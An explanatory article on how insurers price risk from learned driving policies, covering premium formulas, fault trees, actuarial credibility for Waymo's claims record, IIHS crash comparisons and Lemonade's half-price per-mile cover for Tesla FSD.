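# How insurers price risk from learned robot and vehicle policies

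## How does an insurer set a price, and why is a learned policy hard to price?

In insurance, a customer pays a known sum, the premium, and an insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they happen. Owners of cars, trucks and factory machines buy it to cover injuries and damage their machines may cause, and US states set a minimum amount of coverage that every car must carry. Until recently a person drove each of those cars, and insurers based their prices mainly on the driver.

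A growing number of cars and robots run on a learned policy. This is a control rule, usually a neural network, trained on data to turn what the machine senses into what it does. In a car, the policy turns camera images into steering and braking commands many times a second. Its makers adjusted the network's internal numbers over many examples until its commands were mostly good, rather than writing explicit rules such as slowing down when a ball rolls into the road.

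Insurers use the word "policy" for the agreement they sell. From here on, "policy" means only the control rule, and the agreement is called an "insurance contract" or "cover".

### From claims to a premium

Unlike a shopkeeper, an insurer has to set a price before it knows its costs, which depend on accidents that have not happened yet. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a standard textbook for actuaries (the statisticians who set insurance prices), builds the price from a few simple ratios.

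An insurer starts with exposure, the unit in which it counts risk. In home insurance the unit is one house for one year, and in US workers' compensation it is usually a hundred dollars of payroll. For a fleet of vehicles, a mile driven is a natural choice. Frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying the two gives the pure premium, the expected cost of claims per unit of exposure.

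Take a fleet that drives 5 million miles a year, with 2 claims per million miles at an average of $20,000 each:

Pure premium = (2 ÷ 1,000,000) × $20,000 = $0.04 per mile

Over the year that comes to 10 claims and $200,000. An insurer that charged $200,000 would go broke, because it also has to pay staff, brokers, taxes and the cost of handling claims, and its investors want a return. Actuaries call the addition for all this the loading. Some of it is a fixed amount, and some of it, like a broker's commission, is a share of the premium itself. The formula in Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of a free online textbook, handles both:

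Premium = (expected claims + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − V − Q)

V is the share of the premium that goes to variable expenses, and Q is the share for profit and contingencies. Suppose the fleet's insurer has fixed expenses of $15,400, variable expenses of 20% and a profit target of 10%. The premium is then $215,400 ÷ 0.70, or about $308,000, which is a little over 6 cents a mile. Claims are 65% of the premium, and this share is called the loss ratio.

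The profit share partly pays for uncertainty. Claims may exceed the forecast, so the insurer has to hold capital against a bad year, and the people who supply it expect to be paid. With thousands of similar and independent customers, the average loss predicts total claims well and the insurer's risk is modest. Open Actuarial Textbooks warn that the average alone is not enough for a single large contract, such as one covering all of a large corporation's buildings. Insuring a robotaxi fleet is more like insuring that corporation than insuring a thousand families with one car each.

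Uncertainty about the claim frequency also raises the expected cost directly. An underwriter (the person or team that decides whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price) may consider 2 and 6 claims per million miles equally likely. The best estimate is then 4, and the pure premium is 8 cents before the insurer adds any charge for uncertainty.

Werner and Modlin stress that a premium must cover future claims, so past claims matter only as far as they help predict future ones. Actuaries adjust past claims for inflation, changes in the law and changes in the mix of customers. They also allow for claims that nobody has reported yet and for known claims that will cost more than first estimated, so the fleet's 10 claims at the end of the year are an interim count. Ten is also too few to smooth out chance, which hardly matters in the textbook's example of 100,000 claims from 2 million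 exposures. With 10 claims, one unlucky week can change the price, and the insurer must decide how much weight to give the record, which actuaries call its credibility.

The deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays. If the fleet's operator pays the first $5,000 of each claim, and every claim is larger than that, the insurer's expected cost falls from $200,000 to $150,000. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves, so that one very large loss, or many at once, does not ruin them.

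Two behavioural problems, moral hazard and adverse selection, recur throughout this subject. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. An operator with full cover, for example, has less reason to pay for another month of testing. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. If every robotaxi company pays the same average rate, that rate is a bargain for the company with the worst software and poor value for the one with the best.

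### How engineers put a number on a machine

All of this requires an estimate of the frequency. For a machine with a long record, the insurer counts claims. A new machine has no record, but an engineer can often calculate from its parts how likely it is to fail.

The calculation needs failure rates for the parts. In the nuclear industry, Idaho National Laboratory uses operating experience to compile data on how often a pump fails to start when needed, how often it stops while running, and how long a component is out of service for maintenance. One update used data from 2006 to 2020. The results are probability distributions, which show the uncertainty, and the US nuclear regulator uses them in risk models of individual plants.

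Engineers then combine the rates in a fault tree. They start with an undesired event, called the top event, and trace its causes back to basic events. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, describes the two main kinds of junction. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and the probabilities of rare causes roughly add up. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

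Suppose a vehicle cannot brake if both of its hydraulic circuits fail, or if the pedal linkage breaks. Each circuit fails on one trip in 10,000, and the linkage breaks on one trip in 50 million. (These numbers are invented, but real calculations use the same arithmetic.) If the circuits fail independently, the AND gate multiplies their failure rates, so both fail on one trip in 100 million. Adding the linkage gives 3 brake failures per 100 million trips. But if whatever breaks one circuit always breaks the other, both fail on one trip in 10,000, and the second circuit adds no protection.

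Failure mode and effects analysis goes in the opposite direction. The engineer takes the parts one at a time, asks how each could fail, and follows the consequences forward to the whole machine. The method is good at finding weak points and does not require probabilities.

An insurer can use the answer as a first estimate of frequency. If a trip averages 10 miles, the brakes in the example fail 3 times per billion miles. If each failure leads to a $500,000 claim, the expected claims cost is 0.15 cents a mile, or $7,500 a year for the 5-million-mile fleet. The underwriter can also use the analysis to decide what to ask for, since it shows how much a second brake circuit or a better linkage would lower the estimate.

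Such figures are not fully reliable. Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that a fault tree covers only the faults that its analyst considers realistic. They also note that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of success that NASA gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. Still, the method lets engineers and underwriters debate the estimates for each part.

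### The box with no number in it

To calculate the probability of the top event, the analyst must supply a probability for every basic event, but cannot do so for a learned policy.

Stamatelatos and colleagues allow software errors as events, so an analyst can add a box marked "driving software misjudges the scene" to the tree, but it is hard to give that box a probability. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic governed by a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Weights do not wear out or crack, so they have no failure rates. When the network mistakes a cyclist carrying a ladder for something harmless, every weight has the same value as on the day before, when the car drove perfectly. The failure comes from how the network responds to that particular scene. To work out a probability, the analyst would need to know which scenes the network handles badly and how often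 they occur, and there is no list of those scenes.

A fault tree splits a hard question into easier ones, but this helps little with a learned policy. Some developers separate perception, which identifies what is around the car, from planning, which decides what the car should do. If both parts are learned, the analyst now has two parts to assess and no failure probability for either. Adding a spare, the usual remedy for an unreliable part, also helps little. Two copies of the same network looking at the same image will make the same mistake, so combining them with an AND gate does not reduce the probability of failure. Shared software creates a similar problem across a fleet, where one fault can cause many losses together, which insurers call accumulation.

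The handbook's methods also treat each event as a success or a failure, such as a pump starting or failing to start. A car that passes a pedestrian slightly too close and slightly too fast falls between the two, and whether a claim follows may depend on what the pedestrian does.

An underwriter can still use ordinary methods to analyse much of the machine, including its sensors, brakes, steering motors, power supply, computer hardware and emergency stop. Because the branches under an OR gate add up, the risk from these known parts sets a minimum for the whole vehicle, which cannot be safer than its brakes. An independent safety device also reduces the unknown part of the risk by the same proportion, whatever its size. If an emergency stop catches 99 dangerous commands in 100, accidents from bad commands fall to a hundredth of what they would have been. This holds only if the stop does not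 rely on the learned policy to detect the danger. A bumper switch or a light beam around a factory robot meets this condition, but a braking system that uses the same network to recognise people does not.

### Why the driver's record stops helping

A fair objection is that human drivers have no parts list either, and insurers price them using statistics. Insurers have done the same for some driving technology. *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact* (Odom, 2025), an analysis for the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), cites figures from the US insurance industry's research bodies showing that cars with automatic emergency braking had 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes and that claims for damage to other vehicles were 14% lower. The researchers could measure this without examining the braking software, but they needed data on many cars with the system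 and many without it.

So opacity alone does not make a risk uninsurable. A learned policy is hard to price because insurers cannot use the engineer's method, and the statistical method, at least in the form motor insurers know, no longer has its main inputs.

Motor insurers start from a base rate for a typical customer and multiply it by factors that reflect how a particular customer differs. Werner and Modlin list the driver's age and gender, the car's model year and the accident history as typical factors for personal cars. For commercial vehicles, they list the class of driver, the territory and the limit of cover. Some insurers refuse certain customers, such as those with two or more drunk-driving convictions. Odom explains that insurers do this because actuarial studies link a person's past behaviour to the likelihood of future accidents.

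Most of the personal rating factors no longer apply when software replaces the driver. A 19-year-old is expensive to insure because many other 19-year-olds have crashed, but a new release of driving software has no comparable group of peers, and no traffic convictions to look up. Any crash record belongs to the whole fleet. Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* points out that makers often change the software by remote update, so part of that record comes from earlier versions. Injury claims also settle slowly, and a version may be long out of use by the time its claims are settled.

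Territory, limit and, with reservations, model year still work as rating factors. Two cars built in the same month may run different software, so insurers want to know exactly what is installed. *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), a presentation by the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) to state legislators, describes the change as a move from assessing the risk of drivers to assessing the risk of systems. The association's requests include common names for the systems and a way to identify which of them a vehicle carries. For cars in which control passes between a person and software, insurers need information about both the driver and the system.

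Severity is rising as well. Sensors and cameras sit where cars get hit, and Axios puts the average repair cost above $4,700, up more than 96% since 2009, with electric vehicles part of the reason. If automation halved the example fleet's claims but doubled the cost of each, the pure premium would still be 4 cents a mile. This is one reason a good crash record does not automatically lead to a low premium. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finds the crash data from the robotaxi company Waymo promising but narrow. NAMIC says insurers need credible data on frequency, severity, causation and repair costs before they can rate automated miles differently from human ones. As a trade association, it has an interest in asking for more data, but it is right that the premium depends on severity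 as well as frequency.

### How much business is at stake

Motor insurance is a very large market, and automated vehicles are a very small part of it. *Self-driving cars* (Dorn, 2025) puts the US auto insurance industry at $400 billion. According to the rating agency Fitch, insurance for personal cars brings in about 37% of all US property and casualty premiums, and personal and commercial vehicles together account for about 44% (reported by Wells, 2026, in *Fitch warns of structural shift as AV liability moves toward manufacturers*).

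The industry grades automation by level. At Level 2 the driver must supervise throughout, at Level 4 the vehicle drives itself within set conditions without needing a person to step in, and at Level 5 it can do so anywhere. *Carriers urged to match AV spending to adoption* (Cueto, 2026) reports a forecast by the actuarial firm Milliman that Levels 4 and 5 together will make up less than 3% of insured US vehicles by 2035 and shift personal auto revenue by under 2%, which could still be several billion dollars a year. Their share of miles driven could be higher than 3%, because a robotaxi that works all day covers far more miles than a family car. S&P Global (2025) projects that over 23% of new vehicles sold in Greater China will be at Levels 3 to 5 by 2036, against less than 5% in Europe and North America.

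Insurers have little underwriting profit in commercial auto, the line that covers fleets, to absorb mistakes as they begin pricing learned policies. Claims and expenses together exceeded premiums in every year from 2011 to 2024 except 2021, according to Actuarial Review's *Navigating the Impact of Vehicle Automation on Commercial Auto Reserving*. One cause was that claims from earlier years cost more than insurers had allowed for, even though they were insuring human drivers and had decades of records.

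### What an underwriter has to go on

Claims records remain the best evidence because they measure the losses an insurer pays for. But they are scarce and arrive late, and a fleet operator that has paid for its own small losses may hold more of them than any insurer does.

Telemetry, the data a vehicle records about its own operation, is plentiful by comparison. Odom cites an estimate of up to four terabytes a day for a typical automated vehicle. Insurers can use it to identify hard braking and near misses long before there are enough crashes to count, and to establish after a crash whether the person or the system was driving. But access is difficult because carmakers control the logs, owners object to sharing them without consent, and insurers need specialists to read them. APCIA wants owners to control the data and be able to authorise its use in pricing and claims.

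When an insurer has no claims data, it can use tests on a track, in simulation or on a factory floor instead. Their usefulness depends on how closely they resemble the work the robot or vehicle will do.

The underwriter can also account for uncertainty in the contract's terms by setting a low limit or a high deductible, covering only some streets, or requiring the operator to report each software update before it goes live. APCIA asks legislators to leave insurers free to adjust their terms in this way or to decline the risk. Insurers can also learn from the terms an operator accepts. An operator that accepts a $1 million deductible on each crash is risking its own money on its software, and it has seen that software drive far more than the insurer has.

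## How much driving must an insurer see before it trusts the record?

Waymo has the best-documented record of any driverless fleet. It publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody in the driver's seat, which its competitors do not, and it has shared its insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re. By late 2024, the two companies could report 25.3 million driverless miles with only 2 injury claims. An underwriter who relied on that record alone would cut the injury part of the premium by more than 90%, while one who followed a long-standing actuarial rule would cut it by about 4%.

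### What Swiss Re counted

A liability claim is a demand for payment from someone who holds the insured driver responsible for injury or damage. When another driver runs into a robotaxi, the robotaxi's owner usually faces no claim, so Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) uses the number of claims as a proxy for the number of at-fault collisions.

The first of the two Swiss Re studies covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Swiss Re compared the robotaxis with people driving in the same places, using its own records of private cars, calibrated by mileage and zip code. Waymo gives the resulting human rates as 3.26 property damage claims and 1.11 injury claims per million miles. Its own cars had 3 property damage claims, or 0.78 per million miles, and no injury claims. Human drivers would have had only about 4 injury claims over that distance. A fleet twice as safe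 as human drivers would have had none about one time in eight, so the lack of injury claims did not establish how much safer the robotaxis were.

The second study added Los Angeles and Austin and raised the distance to 25.3 million miles. Its human baseline came from over 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles of driving.

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction against 2018–2021 cars |
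|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 90% |

The last column matters because robotaxis are new cars, so some of their lead over the average vehicle could come from automatic braking and similar equipment that any buyer can get. The percentages imply about 64 property damage claims and 20 injury claims for recent models over the same distance. Recent models have roughly a fifth fewer claims than the average car, and Waymo has far fewer than either.

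The human claim rates are based on half a million claims, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 9 property damage claims and 2 injury claims. A single late injury claim would raise Waymo's estimated injury claim rate by half. Both injury claims were still open when the study appeared, so their final cost was unknown.

Waymo supplied the claims and mileage data for this work and announced the results itself, and Swiss Re has been its partner since 2022. The figures are still worth considering, since a reinsurer that misjudges claim frequency loses money. But an underwriter would want to see a count made independently of Waymo.

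Waymo's later updates do not fill this gap, because they cover crashes and not claims. The latest covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Counting crashes regardless of fault, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The 82% is a difference of 841 crashes, which implies about 1,025 for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo's cars. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) suggests that the true difference is larger, since people fail to report about 60% of property damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes. That follows only if the human benchmark leaves out unreported crashes, and Waymo's researchers have added an estimate of them in earlier comparisons.

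### An outside count of crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers help fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from the reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator when an automated vehicle is involved in a crash.

Those reports cannot be compared directly with human crash statistics. Until 2025 companies had to report almost any contact, and one entry describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above roughly $1,000, and many do not report even those. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes go unreported.

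Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the reports one at a time. They reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, along with two whose descriptions were missing, which left 736. For each, they ignored the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. A deployed airbag counted as a yes, while a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally counted as a no. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They marked 80 crashes yes and 79 maybe, then counted every maybe as a yes, which works against the robotaxis. Waymo accounted for 89 of the 159, and 64 of those happened with no human driver in the car.

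The human crash rate came from about 900,000 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. It excluded freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human driver. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The method depends on judgment, as the researchers say. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes. For Waymo's count to reach that number, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they judged too minor. They also checked their decisions against signs of police involvement in the reports, which they found in 68% of the crashes marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. If 16% of the dismissed Waymo incidents should have been counted, Waymo's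 rate would still be about 44% below the human one. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower therefore seems safe, though the exact percentage is less certain.

The differences between cities are large.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
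| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Much of this variation comes from the human rates. Waymo's rates in the first three cities are fairly close together, while the human rate in Phoenix is almost twice that in San Francisco. Some of that gap may reflect limits in the comparison. Arizona drivers must report crashes that cause at least $300 in damage, compared with $1,000 in California, and the human figure for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. An insurer that applied the average 68% discount everywhere would probably charge too little in San Francisco and too much in Phoenix. The Austin figure is nearly useless for pricing, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are consistent with anything from an eighth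 of the human rate to almost four times it.

The 68% is lower than Swiss Re's 88% and 92%, probably mainly because of fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A liability insurer pays mostly for the first kind of crash.

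Injuries fell by 81%, more than crashes did, but an underwriter should be careful with that figure because the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which the car was occupied. Empty seats save a liability insurer money, but they are not evidence of better driving, and the saving shrinks if the cars carry passengers more of the time.

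Jergler (2026) reports in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* that Waymo regards the study as confirming its own analysis of 56.7 million miles, which found 79% fewer injury crashes. The agreement is encouraging, although both analyses use Waymo's mileage figures. Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 comparable driverless crashes by Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but could not calculate a rate because they did not have Cruise's mileage.

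### What two claims are worth

Suppose an underwriter accepts the Swiss Re figures and has to price injury cover for a fleet with this record. The standard approach is to blend the fleet's own record with a prior estimate, here the human rate:

Price = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × human rate

Z is the credibility, a number from 0 to 1. With the human rate set to 1, the fleet's own record is 2 ÷ 26, or about 0.08. The result therefore depends on Z, which actuaries can choose in more than one way.

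The classical method begins with how much a claims count varies by chance. If claims arise independently at a steady rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and a fleet with an expected count of n will typically miss it by about √n. Actuaries commonly give a record full weight when the count has a 90% chance of landing within 5% of its expected value. On a normal curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the requirement is

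1.645 ÷ √n = 0.05, or n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

A smaller record gets partial weight according to a square-root rule. For 2 claims,

Z = √(2 ÷ 1,082) ≈ 0.04

and the price comes out at 96% of the human one. The 25.3 million miles have earned a discount of 4%.

Because this rule counts claims, a safer fleet takes longer to earn credibility. Human drivers would produce 1,082 injury claims in about 1.05 billion miles, while Waymo's cars, at the rate in the study, would need 13.7 billion. Using the 26 expected claims instead of the 2 actual ones helps, but it raises Z only to 16% and lowers the price only to 86% of the price for human drivers.

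A Bayesian actuary instead writes down an opinion about the fleet before looking at its record, as a probability distribution, and then updates it. One convenient choice is a gamma distribution for the fleet's true claim rate, expressed as a multiple of the human rate. With a mean of 1 and a "shape" of 4, it describes an underwriter whose best guess is that the robotaxis are as safe as people, but who attaches a standard deviation of 50% to that guess. Combined with Poisson claims, a gamma distribution makes the update simple addition. The prior has the same effect as an earlier record with 4 actual claims where 4 were expected. Adding the new record gives

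(4 + 2) ÷ (4 + 26) = 0.20

The price is now 20% of the human one, and the weight on the fleet's own record is 26 ÷ 30, or 87%.

The fleet in the earlier example drives 5 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about 5 injury claims over that distance, or about $154,000 in expected claims at a hypothetical average of $30,000 each. Before loadings, the classical actuary would charge the fleet $148,000 and the Bayesian would charge $31,000, based on the same two claims.

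The gap comes from the method and the prior. Actuaries use the classical standard to decide whether a record is stable enough to stand alone, and a record of 2 claims plainly is not. But the square-root rule then hands the remaining 96% of the weight to the human rate without asking whether the human rate is a good guide to a machine. The Bayesian has to answer that question openly, and the price changes a great deal with the answer:

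| Shape of the prior | Standard deviation around the human rate | Weight on the fleet's record | Price as a share of the human price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 96% | 11% |
| 4 | 50% | 87% | 20% |
| 25 | 20% | 51% | 53% |
| 100 | 10% | 21% | 81% |
| 575 | 4% | 4% | 96% |

The last row reproduces the classical price. A Bayesian would therefore charge 96% only if they were nearly certain, before seeing any driving data, that the robotaxis' claim rate was within a few percent of the human rate. That much confidence about a new kind of driver seems hard to justify.

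The shape of 4, which sets the spread, is a judgment and may be wrong. With human customers, an actuary can estimate the spread from how much claim rates differ between fleets, but only one driverless company has published its mileage. The starting mean matters less. An underwriter who used the same shape but expected robotaxis to be twice as dangerous as human drivers would still arrive at a price of 21%.

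A confidence interval shows which claim rates the two claims rule out, without using a prior. Given 2 claims, the exact 95% interval for the expected count runs from 0.24 to 7.2. A fleet with an expected count of 7.2 would have 2 claims or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and a fleet with an expected count of 0.24 would have 2 or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by the 26 claims expected of human drivers gives a range of 1% to 28% of the human rate. The classical price is far above this range, while the Bayesian price is inside it, towards the top.

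The interval accounts only for chance, not for late claims, a move onto freeways or software updates, each of which makes the older miles a weaker guide to the cars now on the road. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars have driven only on urban streets mapped in advance. An underwriter who worries about these things can give the old miles less weight. At half weight, the Bayesian calculation becomes (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 13), or 29%.

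More driving only slowly narrows the gap between the Bayesian and classical prices. If the claim rate in the Swiss Re study held over all 271.3 million miles, Waymo would have about 21 injury claims, compared with 279 expected. The Bayesian price would fall to 9% of the price for human drivers, but the classical price would fall only to 87%.

An underwriter can give the record weight sooner by counting something more common than liability claims. The 185 or so injury crashes in Waymo's latest update would justify a classical credibility weight of about 41%, which would lower the price to roughly two-thirds of that for a human driver. But this count is less relevant, because it includes crashes for which the robotaxi's insurer would owe nothing.

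### What the insurers still ask for

NAMIC, a trade association representing companies that write 53% of US auto insurance, wants credible claims data before insurers rate automated miles differently. *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), submitted to a Senate committee in February, calls for data that is "timely, complete and useful" for underwriting and rating. It also says that legitimate questions remain about the completeness and reliability of the industry's self-reported data.

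The evidence on Waymo only partly covers the four things that Washington lists in NAMIC's demand. The Swiss Re studies give claim frequency for one company. The IIHS study gives an outside view of causation, but it relies on accounts that the companies wrote. Neither source gives repair bills or the average cost of a claim, and 2 open injury claims could not establish that average. The 20% price in the example holds only if a robotaxi's injury claims cost the same as a human driver's.

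NAMIC therefore has a good case on severity and on every company other than Waymo. Its case is weaker on Waymo's claim frequency, where even the unfavourable end of the interval is less than a third of the human rate. An insurer that waits for more data and charges 96% of the human rate when the true risk is 20% will lose the customer to a competitor that charges less, or the operator will self-insure. But if the competitor charges for 20% and the true risk is 28%, its pure premium will cover only about 71% of the claims.

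Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. NAMIC supports a bill in Congress, the AV Safety Data Act, that would make companies report their total miles on public roads and any collision that injures another road user. Teoh and colleagues ask for mileage by month and place, separated by whether a person was supervising. With these data, an underwriter could calculate each company's crash rate and estimate how much the rates differ between companies, the number missing from the Bayesian prior.

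### Deaths need far more miles

An insurer can learn something about injuries from 25 million miles of driving, but not about deaths. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had about one such involvement in their 50 million miles. They had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

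The distance needed follows from the Poisson distribution. If deaths occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, that chance must be no more than 5% at the human rate, so rm must be at least 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20). Taking the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average,

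m = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

The vehicles must drive all the required miles without a death. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if another driver caused it, because the human fatality rate also includes such deaths.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in the formula, so mileage is no longer the main obstacle for the largest fleet. But a fleet five times safer than human drivers would still fail the test about 45% of the time, because it would expect 0.6 deaths over 275 million miles and a single death is enough to fail. The required distance also depends on the benchmark. The IIHS figure works out to a higher rate, 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles, because it covers city streets and counts every vehicle in a crash, so about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

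Deaths are hard for an insurer to price because they are rare but expensive. If the fleet is liable for half of the deaths, and each of those costs $5 million, deaths at the human rate cost 2.7 cents a mile. Non-fatal injuries in the earlier example, priced at 20% of the human rate, cost 0.6 cents. So if the insurer accepts the fleet's record on injuries but has no proof about deaths, deaths account for more than four-fifths of the pure premium for harm to people, even though the fleet may never have had one. Juries can make that part larger, and a leading underwriter warns in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) that fewer injuries may not reduce liability losses in US courts.

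Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so underwriters can use them as some evidence about deaths. If deaths fall in proportion to serious injuries, Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes implies a similar reduction in deaths. That assumption is plausible, since speed and the angle of impact affect both. It is less certain for a learned policy than for a person, because software may fail in ways that people rarely do. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit the pedestrian and then dragged them along the road. Teoh and colleagues cite this crash and the 2018 death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car as enough to shut down the programmes involved.

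An underwriter can apply different credibility to different layers of the same contract. The price of covering the first $1 million of each claim, where most injury claims fall, can follow the fleet's own record fairly closely, while the price of cover above that stays near the rate for human drivers until the fleet has driven enough miles.

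## What is being priced when a human still supervises the car?

Nobody sits in the driver's seat of a Waymo robotaxi, so its claims record reflects the software. Far more automated driving happens in cars with a person at the wheel. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier meant to win European approval, reports that owners have driven over 6.5 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, about 24 times Waymo's driverless total. FSD is a learned policy that steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions using eight cameras. Tesla classes it as Level 2, so the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. A cabin camera checks that the driver is watching, and the car slows to a stop if the driver ignores warnings for long enough.

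A crash therefore usually needs two failures. The software has to do something dangerous, and the driver has to miss it. Suppose the software makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and drivers fail to catch 1 in 500. The result is 0.2 crashes per million miles. Now suppose a new version makes only 25 such errors, but drivers have grown so used to good driving that they miss 1 in 100. The rate rises to 0.25, although the software is four times better. (These numbers are invented.)

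An underwriter who insures the car is pricing the driver and the software together. Tesla likewise argues that FSD should not be judged on its manoeuvres alone, because driver monitoring and takeovers are part of what makes it safe. Tesla's data so far show no sign that drivers are becoming less attentive. On highways, the cabin camera detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with FSD on, compared with 1.34 in manual driving, though a camera can detect drooping eyelids more easily than inattention.

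### Half price by the mile

In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade began selling car insurance with a fixed base rate plus a charge for each mile, which is half as much when FSD is driving as when a human is. The customer must let Lemonade read data from the car through Tesla's Fleet API, a data link for outside companies. This data shows when FSD is on, so Lemonade can count software miles and human miles separately without a plug-in device or a form to fill in. The car must have Tesla's Hardware 4 computer or later and recent firmware.

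Take a base rate of $40 a month and a charge of 6 cents a mile. A customer who drives 1,000 miles by hand pays $100. If FSD drives 700 of those miles, the bill becomes

$40 + (300 × $0.06) + (700 × $0.03) = $79

The saving is 21%, not 50%, because the discount doesn't apply to the base rate or the 300 miles driven by hand. Even a customer who never drove by hand would save only 30%.

The price of a mile driven by software still depends on the person supervising it. If a 19-year-old pays 15 cents per mile to drive manually and a 45-year-old pays 6, a 50% discount brings their software miles to 7.5 cents and 3 cents, though the same network steers both cars. The difference makes sense if the younger driver is also a worse supervisor, but less so if the software prevents most of the mistakes for which insurers charge young drivers extra. A flat percentage discount is accurate only if FSD cuts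 everyone's risk in the same proportion, and no published data show whether it does.

According to Insurance Journal, Lemonade began sales in Arizona on January 26 and planned to follow in Oregon a month later. Colorado and Indiana came next, and Phillips (2026), in *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile a Tesla*, reports a launch in Missouri on September 2. Lemonade's car insurance as a whole is available in 14 states, according to Hemenway's *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* (2026). At launch Lemonade promised lower prices as the software became safer. In late October the discount was still about 50%, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026).

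Lemonade has not shown whether the product makes money. When an analyst asked in July what the company had learned about the frequency and severity of claims, its chief financial officer, Tim Bixby, said it was "awfully early". He described the sample as small and the trends as positive but gave no figures (Lemonade, 2026). Hemenway's account of the November results includes no figures for this product either.

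Too large a discount would quickly hurt Lemonade. Suppose claims take up 65% of its normal charge, as in the fleet example, or 3.9 of the 6 cents it charges per mile. If FSD halves the risk, claims cost just under 2 cents per mile driven with FSD, which is the same 65% of the 3-cent price. If FSD cuts the risk by only 30%, claims cost 2.7 cents, which leaves almost nothing for expenses. Phillips also reports that the share of quoted new customers who buy is about 70% higher for this product than for comparable ordinary cover. The extra customers are good for Lemonade if the price is right, but they add to the damage if it is too low.

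### Where the 50% comes from

Lemonade has given two accounts of where the 50% figure comes from. Its product page says Tesla's data show that FSD miles are twice as safe as manual ones, so they should cost half as much. Lemonade's *Insuring Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a set of slides for a July meeting of state insurance legislators, likewise cites a roughly 50% reduction in crashes "reported" by Tesla. But on the earnings call the same month, Bixby called the 50% "really our number" and said it came from data Lemonade had analysed while designing the product.

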